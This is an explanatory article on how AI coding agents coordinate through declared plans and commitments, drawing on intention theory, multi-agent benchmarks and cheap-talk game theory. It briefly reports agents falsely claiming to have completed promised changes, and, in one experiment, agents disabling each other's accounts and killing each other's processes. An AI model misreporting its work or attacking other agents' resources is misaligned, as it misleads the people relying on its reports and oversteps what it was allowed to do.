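# Coordination between AI agents through declared plans and commitments

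## What it means for one agent to declare a plan to another

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and sending messages. When several agents work on one task or draw on the same resources, each can announce what it is going to do so that the others can plan around it. An announcement is a declared plan if it covers several steps, their order and what they depend on.

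Computer scientists have studied such messages since the 1980s, at first with agents whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer had written out explicitly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts those programs with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from training and whose knowledge nobody can directly inspect. These agents also talk to one another in ordinary language, which is flexible but easily ambiguous. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) says that an increase in real-world interaction between agents is imminent, as agents take on more work in shared codebases and markets.

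### Two agents and one function

Two coding agents share a repository. Agent A has the task of changing `load_user`, a function that looks up a user by name. At present the function raises an error when the user does not exist. A will make it return `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". At the same time, and from the same starting copy of the code, agent B is writing a login page that calls `load_user`. B reads the function as it stands and writes this:

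```python
try:
    user = load_user(name)
except UserNotFound:
    return show_error("No such user")
check_password(user, password)
```

B's page is correct for the code that B can see, and A's new function does what A's task requires. Git, the version-control program that combines their edits, finds no conflict because the two agents worked in different files. But when someone mistypes a name, `load_user` returns `None`, so the `except` branch never runs and `check_password` crashes because it has no user to check.

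Language-model agents reliably fail in this way when someone sets up the conditions. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) took 12 helper functions from Django, a Python web framework, and had a script rename each one, add a required argument or change its return type while an agent wrote code that called it. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the combined code failed tests that each change had passed alone. Nobody knows how often this happens in everyday work. When the same researchers had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes from Django's history, they found one such failure in 834 runs, but developers and reviewers had probably already made those changes compatible.

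### Ways of managing a dependency

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. A and B have what the paper calls a producer/consumer relationship, because A produces a function that B's page uses. Such a relationship can include a prerequisite dependency, where the producer must finish before the consumer can start and someone must notify the consumer. It can also include a usability dependency, where the product must come in a form the consumer can use. The `load_user` case is mainly about usability, because B can start work at once if it knows what shape A's result will have.

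Coordination is difficult because agents work at the same time with separate information. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured this difficulty on pairs of programming tasks that have to agree on an interface. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks solved 86% of the pairs. Two agents working in parallel, each given one task and unaware of the other agent, solved 57%. In about half of the failures on such pairs, the edits merged cleanly but disagreed about a name, a signature or the shape of the data. In one of the paper's examples, a lookup function returns a list to a caller that expects a dictionary.

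An obvious remedy is a central planner that sees both requests and assigns compatible pieces of work. This arrangement often has the lowest overhead. In the formal models that Malone and Crowston survey, centralised schemes had lower coordination costs than decentralised markets but were more vulnerable when a processor failed. Mediratta and colleagues add that if thousands of developers each send an agent into one codebase, a planner that must first gather every request becomes a bottleneck.

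Agents can coordinate through fixed rules, without a planner. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for agents, which Decker (1995) describes as restricting what the agents may do. For example, a team might forbid changing what a public function returns without also renaming the function. Carlini used a cruder rule in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), where 16 agents worked on one compiler. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026), an agent that picked up a task wrote a file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` into a shared folder, and the others saw the file and chose a different task. This rule keeps two agents from doing the same job, but it would not help A and B, which already have different jobs.

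B could also look at A's working copy from time to time and infer the rest, but it would see only what A has already written and may misread it. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents that took turns on a repository see the history of earlier edits, overwriting rose from 15% of hand-offs to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Comments can make the code easier to interpret correctly, though other agents see them no earlier than the code itself. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which each agent labels its code with its name and a line on what the block is for.

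The advantage of a declared plan over observation is that B can learn what A intends before A has written anything. The weakness is that B has to rely on something that has not happened yet. Real systems mix all of these methods. For example, Carlini's task files are short announcements, and a rule makes them binding.

### Prediction, intention, announcement, commitment

Four things can all pass for "knowing what A will do", and a designer has to keep them apart.

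Suppose B notices that A's recent edits were all in the accounts module and predicts that A will probably edit it again. A need not know about this prediction. If A then weighs returning `None` against returning an empty user record and decides on `None`, it has an intention, whether or not it tells anyone. When A writes to B, "I will change `load_user` so that it returns `None` for a missing user", it makes an announcement. Nothing in the message guarantees that it reports A's intention faithfully, since A can announce a change it is still undecided about or does not intend to make.

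A commitment is an announced action that one agent owes another. If B asks A to hold to the new behaviour because the login page will depend on it, and A agrees, A is the debtor and B the creditor. The commitment lasts until A makes the change, B releases A from it, or one of them cancels it under whatever rules they share. If A quietly breaks the commitment, it has failed to deliver something it owed B, and a system can record that and act on it, whereas a failed prediction means only that B guessed wrong.

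For a language model agent, "intention" in practice refers to what the agent has decided to do and then acts on, such as an item on the task list it is working through. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, warns that a program can have some properties of intention without the others that people expect to come with them. An agent that writes "I intend to" may still not follow through, so its behavior has to be tested.

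### Bratman's account of intention

Most of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argued that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and the decision changes how they reason afterwards. Intentions are also held to a stricter standard of consistency than desires. A person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because the person could not fit them into a plan they believe possible.

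An agent can try to do something without intending to do it. Bratman imagines a skilled player playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. Aiming at both is still sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would not be. A coding agent that drafts two versions of `load_user` to see which one passes the tests is in a similar position. It hasn't settled on either version, so the most it can honestly announce is that the function will change.

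Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that agents need to settle some things in advance because thinking takes time, and the world changes while they think. An agent that reconsidered every option at every moment would act too late or on stale assumptions. In their example, a person plans to attend a meeting. The person then has to work out how to get there on time, rules out anything that would make attendance impossible, and can arrange the rest of the day on the assumption of being at the meeting.

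Bratman and colleagues made the second of these roles a component of their design for an artificial agent. A "compatibility filter" compares each new option with the agent's existing plans, and only options that fit go on to full deliberation. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation or it saves nothing, and the designers accept that such a filter will make mistakes, letting through some options that clash and blocking some that do not. Plans must also be fairly stable, though an agent may drop one when the rules on revision allow it. They can be partial, so someone can decide to buy a book before choosing a route to the shop or a credit card to pay with.

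Philosophers still disagree about what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes competing views, including that of some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, who deny that an intention is a mental state and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. A system designer doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because coordination depends on the role a settled plan plays in later reasoning.

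### From one agent's plan to another's options

Bratman's 1984 paper mentions plans that coordinate "my activities with yours". Ephrati, Pollack and Ur (1995) turned this idea into a method in *Deriving Multi-Agent Coordination Through Filtering Strategies*. They started from a single-agent design, in which an agent tends to pass over options that clash with its own goals, and extended it to options that clash with the goals the agent knows or presumes others to have. Their first experiments suggested that agents could coordinate this way without explicit negotiation.

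A's announcement lets B filter its options against a stated plan, which is more exact than a presumed goal. Before the message, B might catch the error, check for `None`, write its own lookup or wait for A to finish. Once B accepts the message, it can rule out a page that only catches the error and stop considering that option. B then has a narrower problem, deciding what the page should do with `None`, and an assumption on which to base its tests. A's plan now plays all three roles from the meeting example in B's reasoning.

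The beliefs that B takes from A's plan are weaker than A's beliefs about the present, however. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) separates an agent's beliefs about the world as it is from "weak" beliefs, which assume that the agent will carry out its intentions. For example, a household robot intends to buy food and so believes that it will be able to cook. If it gives up the shopping, it must also give up that belief, and may have to give up any plan built on it. The paper's logic covers one agent and its own intentions, but the distinction extends naturally to B. B can check that `load_user` raises an error. Its belief that `load_user` will return `None` is weak, because it depends on A's intention. B should therefore record which parts of the login page rely on that belief.

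People have some reason to rely on each other's declared plans because, as Bridewell observes, they mostly carry out their intentions and feel social pressure to keep to the ones they have made public. A program may not be under any such pressure, so B needs another reason to believe that A will do what it declared. The first place to look is A's incentives.

### The same choice as a game

Game theory describes incentives compactly. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table called the payoff matrix. Suppose that A has not yet decided what to do, and that both agents receive the same score for the finished repository: 2 if the login page works and A's change is included, 1 if the page works but `load_user` still raises its error, and 0 if the page crashes. The first number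 in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B checks for `None` | B catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns `None`** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps the error** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If A returns `None`, B's best response is to check for `None`. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. The top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria. Both agents could do better than they do in the bottom-right cell, but only if they both change their actions.

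B's best choice depends on how likely it thinks each row is. Let *p* be B's estimate of the probability that A returns `None`. Checking for `None` earns B 2*p* on average, and catching the error earns 1 − *p*, so checking is better when *p* is above one third. Because the agents want the same thing, an announcement that B finds even moderately believable is enough to make checking the better choice. With other payoffs, A might gain by misleading B, and B should then give the same announcement less weight.

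The matrix also assumes that B knows the top row exists. In the repository, B has read a function that raises an error and has no reason to suspect that anyone is about to change it. As far as B can tell, the game has only the bottom row, so catching the error is clearly right. A, unaware of the login page, returns `None`, and they get a payoff of 0 although neither has reasoned badly. B therefore needs A's message to learn that there is a choice, as well as to choose between the two equilibria.

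### What agent B must know, and when

B doesn't need to know most of A's plan. How A rewrites the database query inside `load_user` makes no difference to the login page. B does need to know what the function will return for a missing user, whether anything else about calling it will change, such as its name or arguments, and how firm these decisions are. *Claim Plane* (2026), a protocol for parallel coding agents, has each agent declare the changes it is committed to separately from those it might need. Declaring a possible change does not reserve the right to edit anything.

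The order in which the changes go live is easy to forget. If B's page goes live before the new `load_user`, it will run against the old version for a while. A page that only checks for `None` will then crash on the old error, so B has to either wait or handle both the error and `None` until the new version is live. Handling both is also a reasonable precaution when B doubts the announcement, though doing so for many changing functions would fill the code with branches that never run.

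The message is most useful after A settles on `None` and before B writes its error handling. Before A decides, it has nothing definite to report. Once B has written the code, it must go back and rewrite a few lines, which is little work until the changes merge and somebody has to trace a crash through two agents' work. The message must also still be in B's prompt when B needs it. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact in a language model's prompt serves the current session and doesn't change the model. If B restarts, the harness (the software around the model that runs its tool calls, passes its messages and keeps shared state) has to supply A's announcement again.

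Good information at the right time helps agents a lot. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short message describing the other change, 89 of their 108 Django runs (82%) were correct. But a template had generated that message from a completed change, so it was accurate and available from the start. Agents that write their own messages during the work do less well. On the interface tasks of Mediratta and colleagues, parallel agents solved 57% of the pairs without contact, 63% with free messaging, and 71% when instructed to announce each intended change and reconcile it with the other agent before continuing. The agents mostly wrote about the right things, but some read the messages too late or never opened them, and others agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

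## Deciding whether to divide the work at all

In the interface experiment of Mediratta and colleagues, one agent doing both tasks did better than two agents working in parallel, even when the two announced their changes to each other. The single agent didn't need announcements because its decisions on one task were already in its prompt when it switched to the other. A builder should therefore consider whether a second agent is worth having before designing its messages.

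### What a second agent cost on CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task consists of two features for the same version of a library, such as two new options for one function. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. They are also compatible, since for every group of features the researchers wrote one patch that implements all of them and passes all the tests. But the features are close enough together that their reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks.

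Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the repository, so it cannot see the other's code. The agents can send each other free-form messages, which appear in the recipient's prompt at the next step. When both agents finish, a program merges their changes. It tries Git's ordinary merge, then a merge that keeps both versions of any conflicting lines, and finally a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features and must pass the same tests.

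All five models did worse in pairs:

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the top two rows as a success rate of about 25% for pairs, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. The exact counts are slightly more favourable to the pairs. Models that coded better alone did not necessarily keep more of their successes in pairs. MiniMax-M2 was a middling coder on its own and lost the largest share of its successes, about 61%, when it worked in pairs. The gap between single agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Easy tasks may leave agents more effort for coordination, and a single agent rarely succeeds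 on the hardest tasks, so a pair can't do much worse.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature that had to pass, as in the main experiment, success would fall somewhat even with perfect coordination. If every feature passes independently with the same probability, a rate of 68.6% for two features implies about 83% for each, which gives 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are well below that, so the larger teams probably had more trouble coordinating. The number of pairs whose plans have to fit together also grows, from one with two agents to six with four. But the 46 tasks came from only three sets, so the rates could be quite different on other tasks.

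### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message tool, as a controlled test of communication. With Git's ordinary merge alone, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 13.9% to 20.4%, because fewer of their edits collided. But once the program had also repaired simple conflicts, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The average over all five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. So most of the collisions that agents avoided by talking seem to have been ones a merge tool could repair, and talking took up as much as a fifth of their steps.

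Work that merges cleanly still fails if the agents disagree about what the code should do. One pair of agents worked on Jinja, a template library with a `groupby` filter that groups items by an attribute. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option that is off by default, and the other a `reverse` option. Both options belong on the same line, the function's signature. The agents exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the agent responsible for `reverse` put both options in its own patch, and it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. One sentence giving the right default would have been enough to fix this, but the other agent did not correct it, and the task failed.

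The prompt probably contributed to this pattern. It required agents to prevent merge conflicts and recommended sharing exact file paths and line ranges, but it included no instruction to agree on defaults or return values. Agents that talk mainly about line numbers may just be following instructions. Newer agents did better when Mediratta and colleagues told them to announce and reconcile each interface change.

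For agents A and B, which edit different files, an agreement about lines would be useless. They need to agree on what `load_user` returns.

### Early plans and the causes of failure

When a pair's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had more plans per question (2.04 versus 1.31) and more mentions of line numbers (32.6 versus 22.5) than runs with conflicts.

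These are only correlations, because the agents chose when to send a plan. An early plan may be a sign of a clear task or a capable model rather than the reason for the clean merge. Khatua and colleagues found the same association in seven of eight bands of difficulty, so the early planners probably did not simply have easier tasks. The outcome measured was also merge conflicts, and the test with and without messages showed that avoiding them did little for success.

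The researchers read 50 runs in which pairs failed and assigned a cause to each. In 42% of them the cause was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent announced that it would call its partner's function `get_global_filters()`, and the partner announced where its own code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though the partner's code would not be there, so the merge failed.

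Another 32% were failures of commitment, where an agent did not do what it had promised. In one run, an agent promised to add two parameters to a constructor and then reported that it had added both, but the merged code had only one. Its partner could not see the agent's branch and had to rely on the report. The remaining 26% were failures of communication. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so both continued on their own assumptions.

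If B read A's message about `None` but still wrote code to catch the old error, that would be a failure of expectation. It would be a failure of commitment if B checked for `None` as agreed but A's code still raised the old error. A builder needs to know which one happened, because making A's promises more reliable won't help if B ignores them.

The percentages are rough because they rest on human judgement of 50 runs. All 50 runs failed, so the percentages do not show how often successful pairs also ignored messages or broke promises. No one removed one cause and measured how much the success rate rose. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training models to distrust claims they cannot check makes the models worse at relying on a partner, but they did not test this.

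### Later results on the same benchmark

Newer systems score much higher. One is *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a harness in which agents propose working rules after repeated failures, for example that someone must check every changed interface against a written specification. The harness then applies the rules that the team adopts. Du, Zhang and colleagues first audited the benchmark and excluded 183 pairs as broken, more than a quarter of the total. If nobody could pass those pairs, the original figures understate what both single agents and pairs of agents could do. On the remaining 469, two agents using Relic solved 79.1%. Among systems released by others, the best with equal peers solved 59.1% and the best with a lead agent solved 74.4%.

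A better model also does better alone, so a higher score for two agents does not show that dividing the work no longer hurts performance. Du and colleagues therefore compared the arrangements on 47 pairs, using Claude Opus 4.6 in each. One agent solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13, and two agents using Relic solved 28. So sharing the work still halved this newer model's successes, and a better harness recovered them. The two extra successes over the single agent are too few to show that two agents are better than one.

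### Large teams that worked

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in the proof language Lean. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that divides the work unusually strictly.

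Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents can't just fill in the gaps in a shared set of proof files, because the agents' edits depend on one another and a change in one file can force the computer to recheck every file that builds on it. The Prove2Me platform separates each theorem's statement from its proof. Nobody can alter a statement once it is posted, so agents can use it in other proofs before anyone has proved it. An agent that finds a theorem too hard can prove it from several smaller statements, which become open tasks for other agents. A shared graph records which statements depend on which, and agents consult it to see what is ready to work on.

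An open statement works much like an announcement, because other agents can read exactly what they will be able to rely on, long before the proof exists. It is as if A had published the inputs and outputs of `load_user` in a form nobody could change, and left the code for later.

Lean can check that a proof matches its statement, but agents can still spend days on a false statement. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma, but before anyone had written a proof that used it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. Because the platform had checked each proof separately, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project and ran two independent checking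 tools on the result.

Dividing the work this way led to a lot of duplication. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word repeats of one in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication is tolerable in a proof that only has to be correct, but would be a serious defect in software that people have to maintain.

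In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. They worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. A lead agent split the problem into parts for 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database and submitted proofs through Git, where a grader checked them. The result suggests that strong models do not need as much specialised tooling to organise themselves. However, the agents started from 60 fixed statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so they did not have to do much of the hardest dividing themselves.

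Teams have also succeeded at other kinds of work. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Google (2026) reports that teams of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents, which criticise and revise one another's work over hours or days, solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. These projects show that teams can finish very large jobs, but measuring how much the teamwork contributed would require a comparison with agents working alone.

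### What extra agents add and what they cost

Anthropic compared a team of agents with independent agents at finding software vulnerabilities. The team's 45 agents had a set of 15 open-source projects, a shared forum and instructions to review each other's findings. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's finds were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per vulnerability. The team's main advantage seems to have been its freedom to choose where to search, which a builder could also give to a single agent.

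When agents hunt for bugs, one that misses a bug does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game, whose parts do depend on each other. As the teams grew, the share of proposed changes that the agents merged fell, steeply for the older models. In teams of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 merge proposals and closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Prescribing roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all of the games were bad.

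More agents also use more tokens, sometimes far more. Du and colleagues ran longer software projects with three models and counted how many groups of related acceptance tests the finished code passed completely. A single agent passed 8.2% of the groups and used 3.4 million tokens per run. An ordinary team of eight passed 16.0% but used 45.2 million. Another team, whose harness chose routine actions with a scoring formula instead of asking the model each time, passed 14.1% with 4.3 million. Both teams did better than the single agent, but the second achieved most of the gain with less than a tenth of the ordinary team's tokens. In one traced run, the ordinary team accepted 168 patches from its members but merged only two pull requests into the shared code.

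Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked a team of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to each other. A builder who wants variety has to supply it, for instance by giving the agents different tasks or information.

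Spreading information across agents can be harmful when they must make one decision together. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts scattered among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

Dividing the work can do even more harm when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the budget. Stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages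 helped with the food orders.

Incompatible instructions are worse. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents sensibly asked a human to step in, since no division of labour can satisfy three contradictory orders.

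### When to divide

A team that fails more often can still be worth using if it is faster. Suppose that two agents need half as long per attempt as one, that tests reveal every failure, and that the agents retry with the same chance of success each time. If an attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the job takes *t*/*p* on average. At the CooperBench success rates, a pair of GPT-5 agents would finish only 14% sooner than a single agent and do 1.7 times as much work. At the rates that Mediratta and colleagues measured for agents that reconcile their announcements, a pair would finish 39% sooner and do 1.2 times as much work. Real retries help less than this because agents that misunderstand a task once are likely to do so again. If no test covers the combined result, failures go unnoticed and the time saved is worth little.

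If a job fits comfortably in one agent's context and nobody is in a hurry, one agent should do it. One agent should also take any pieces that depend on the same undecided question, since separate agents would have to settle it through messages, which can arrive late or be ignored. Dividing makes sense when the pieces are large compared with what they have to agree on, when someone can settle those points before the work starts, and when a machine can check the combined result. The Fermat proof met these conditions unusually well, but the fantasy game did not, because its parts kept changing together and no test could measure whether it was fun.

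By this standard, one agent should do both A's change and B's login page. Together they take a few dozen lines, and both depend on what `load_user` does when a user is missing. An agent with both tasks could choose to return `None` and write the matching check straight away.

If forty pages call `load_user`, the work is worth dividing. One agent should first decide on the function's new behaviour and write a test that looks up an unknown user. It can then hand out the pages to other agents, because the decision they all depend on has been made and each page is a separate job. The pages also need their own tests, which someone has to run on the merged code.

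The work is often already divided, because A works for one developer and B for another. The developers could still give both requests to one agent, as the results of Paliskara and colleagues suggest they should. Or B could wait until A's change has merged, which takes longer but lets B read the finished function instead of relying on a forecast. If neither is practical, B has to plan around what A announces, and the two developers may want different things.

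## Judging from the incentives whether an announcement can be believed

When A writes to B that `load_user` will return `None`, the message does not bind A, and sending it does not directly change either side's payoffs. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that these messages can be useful, but that being able to talk does not guarantee the best outcome. The receiver may act on the message, and that affects both sides. If a deceived receiver would do something that also hurts the sender, even a ruthless sender has a reason to tell the truth.

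B can therefore judge an announcement partly by what A would gain if B believed it. This requires B to know A's payoffs, which for an AI agent depend on its goal. A builder who wrote the instructions for both agents knows their goals fairly well. If A belongs to someone else, B may have to guess A's goal.

Looking at incentives will not reveal carelessness. The agents on CooperBench had nothing to gain by misleading each other, yet some broke their promises.

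### Two tests for an announcement

Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. They call it self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true, and only then. Anyone who has the payoff matrix can run both tests:

1. Find the receiver's best response to the announced action.
2. Suppose that the receiver responds in this way. The announcement is self-committing if the announced action is then the sender's best choice.
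3. Now suppose that the sender secretly plans something else. The announcement is self-signalling if, for every such plan, the sender would do worse if the receiver believed the announcement than if the receiver knew the real plan. A truthful sender must also want the receiver to believe it.

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together. Three of the town's restaurants are equally good, and the fourth, the Empire, is worse. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

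| | Roberto: 1 | Roberto: 2 | Roberto: 3 | Roberto: Empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Susan: 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Susan: 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **Susan: 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, −2 |
| **Susan: Empire** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Susan tells Roberto that she is going to restaurant 2. If he believes her, he will go there, and then she does best by going there too. If she were secretly going to restaurant 1 and he believed her, she would eat alone and get a payoff of 0, whereas telling him the truth would have given her 3. So the announcement passes both tests. A's message about `load_user` also passes them if the two agents share one score, because if A planned to keep the old error, it would score better if B kept catching it.

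An announcement can pass both tests and still propose a poor plan. If Susan names the Empire, Roberto should believe her, although they will get only 1 each. Two credible announcements can also conflict. Suppose that A would rather return `None` and B would rather keep the error, but both care most about matching. Each agent's announcement is believable on its own, but if they announce different plans at the same time, they still don't know which to follow. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. Letting one agent speak first avoids the problem.

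The prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Here Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work on a joint project:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan promises high effort. If Roberto believes her, his best response is low effort, which gives him 8 instead of 7, and Susan then does better by breaking her promise. She would gain by breaking it even if he worked hard. The promise is not self-signalling either, because she would like him to work hard whatever she plans to do. Two AI agents are in this position if both benefit from careful checks of their shared code but each agent's developer pays for the checks that agent runs.

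The hard case is the stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone:

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope believes that Artemis will hunt stag, she will hunt stag too. Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the announcement is self-committing. But if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope believes her and 7 if Calliope knows the truth, because there is less competition for the rabbits when Calliope hunts stag. Artemis wants Calliope to believe the announcement whether or not it is true, so it is not self-signalling.

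Agents could easily meet a game like this. For example, A and B might each be able to move their half of a program to a new interface. The program improves if both move, but an agent that moves alone ends up with code that doesn't work. An agent that stays behind while the other moves has the shared test server to itself for a while, so each agent benefits if the other moves, whether or not it moves too.

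### Talk that everyone ignores

Every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which the talk has no effect. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender may as well send random ones, and if the messages are random, the receiver is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists even in the restaurant game, where nobody has any reason to lie.

Farrell and Rabin reply that people who share a language instead start from the literal meaning of a message and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. A receiver may disbelieve an announcement, but has no good reason to treat it as meaningless. Farrell and Rabin remark that people who do so in the restaurant game "tend to eat alone". The CooperBench agents that ignored their partners' plans made the same mistake.

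Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, worked out what a shared language can guarantee. Lo's model assumes both players know that the receiver will never take a message to mean its opposite, then repeatedly removes any strategy that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. If a game passes both tests, only the coordinated outcome that the sender likes best remains. In a game like the stag hunt, every outcome survives, including those where the players fail to coordinate.

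### How sure the receiver has to be

A receiver that cannot rule out a lie can still work out how likely the truth must be. Let *q* be the probability, in Calliope's view, that Artemis will hunt stag after announcing it. Calliope expects 9*q* from hunting stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from hunting rabbits. Stag is at least as good when

9*q* ≥ 7 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 7/8.

The same calculation works for any game with this structure. Let *G* be what the receiver gains by following a true announcement instead of playing safe, and *L* what it loses by following a false one. The receiver should follow the announcement if *q* is at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the stag hunt, *G* is 1 and *L* is 7, so Calliope needs *q* to be at least 7/8. For `load_user` with a shared score, *G* is 2 and *L* is 1, which gives the earlier threshold of one third.

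Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had people play three versions of the stag hunt that differ only in what a player gets for hunting stag alone:

| Game | Stag alone | *G* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 7/8 (88%) |

The second threshold should be 6/7, not the 5/6 that Charness gives in a footnote. A threshold of 5/6 would require a payoff of 20 for hunting stag alone, but his payoff table has 10, as do the sample instructions for participants in his working paper *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998).

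### Aumann's argument

Robert Aumann concluded in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk should have no effect in the stag hunt, because a player will announce stag whether he intends to hunt stag or rabbits. In a passage that Charness quotes, he argues that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". If Calliope thought before the message that Artemis was 50% likely to hunt stag, she should still think so afterwards, and 50% is far below 7/8.

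Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. If Artemis has chosen rabbits before she speaks, she has every reason to lie. If she speaks first and chooses later, she may expect Calliope to believe her, which makes hunting stag her best choice.

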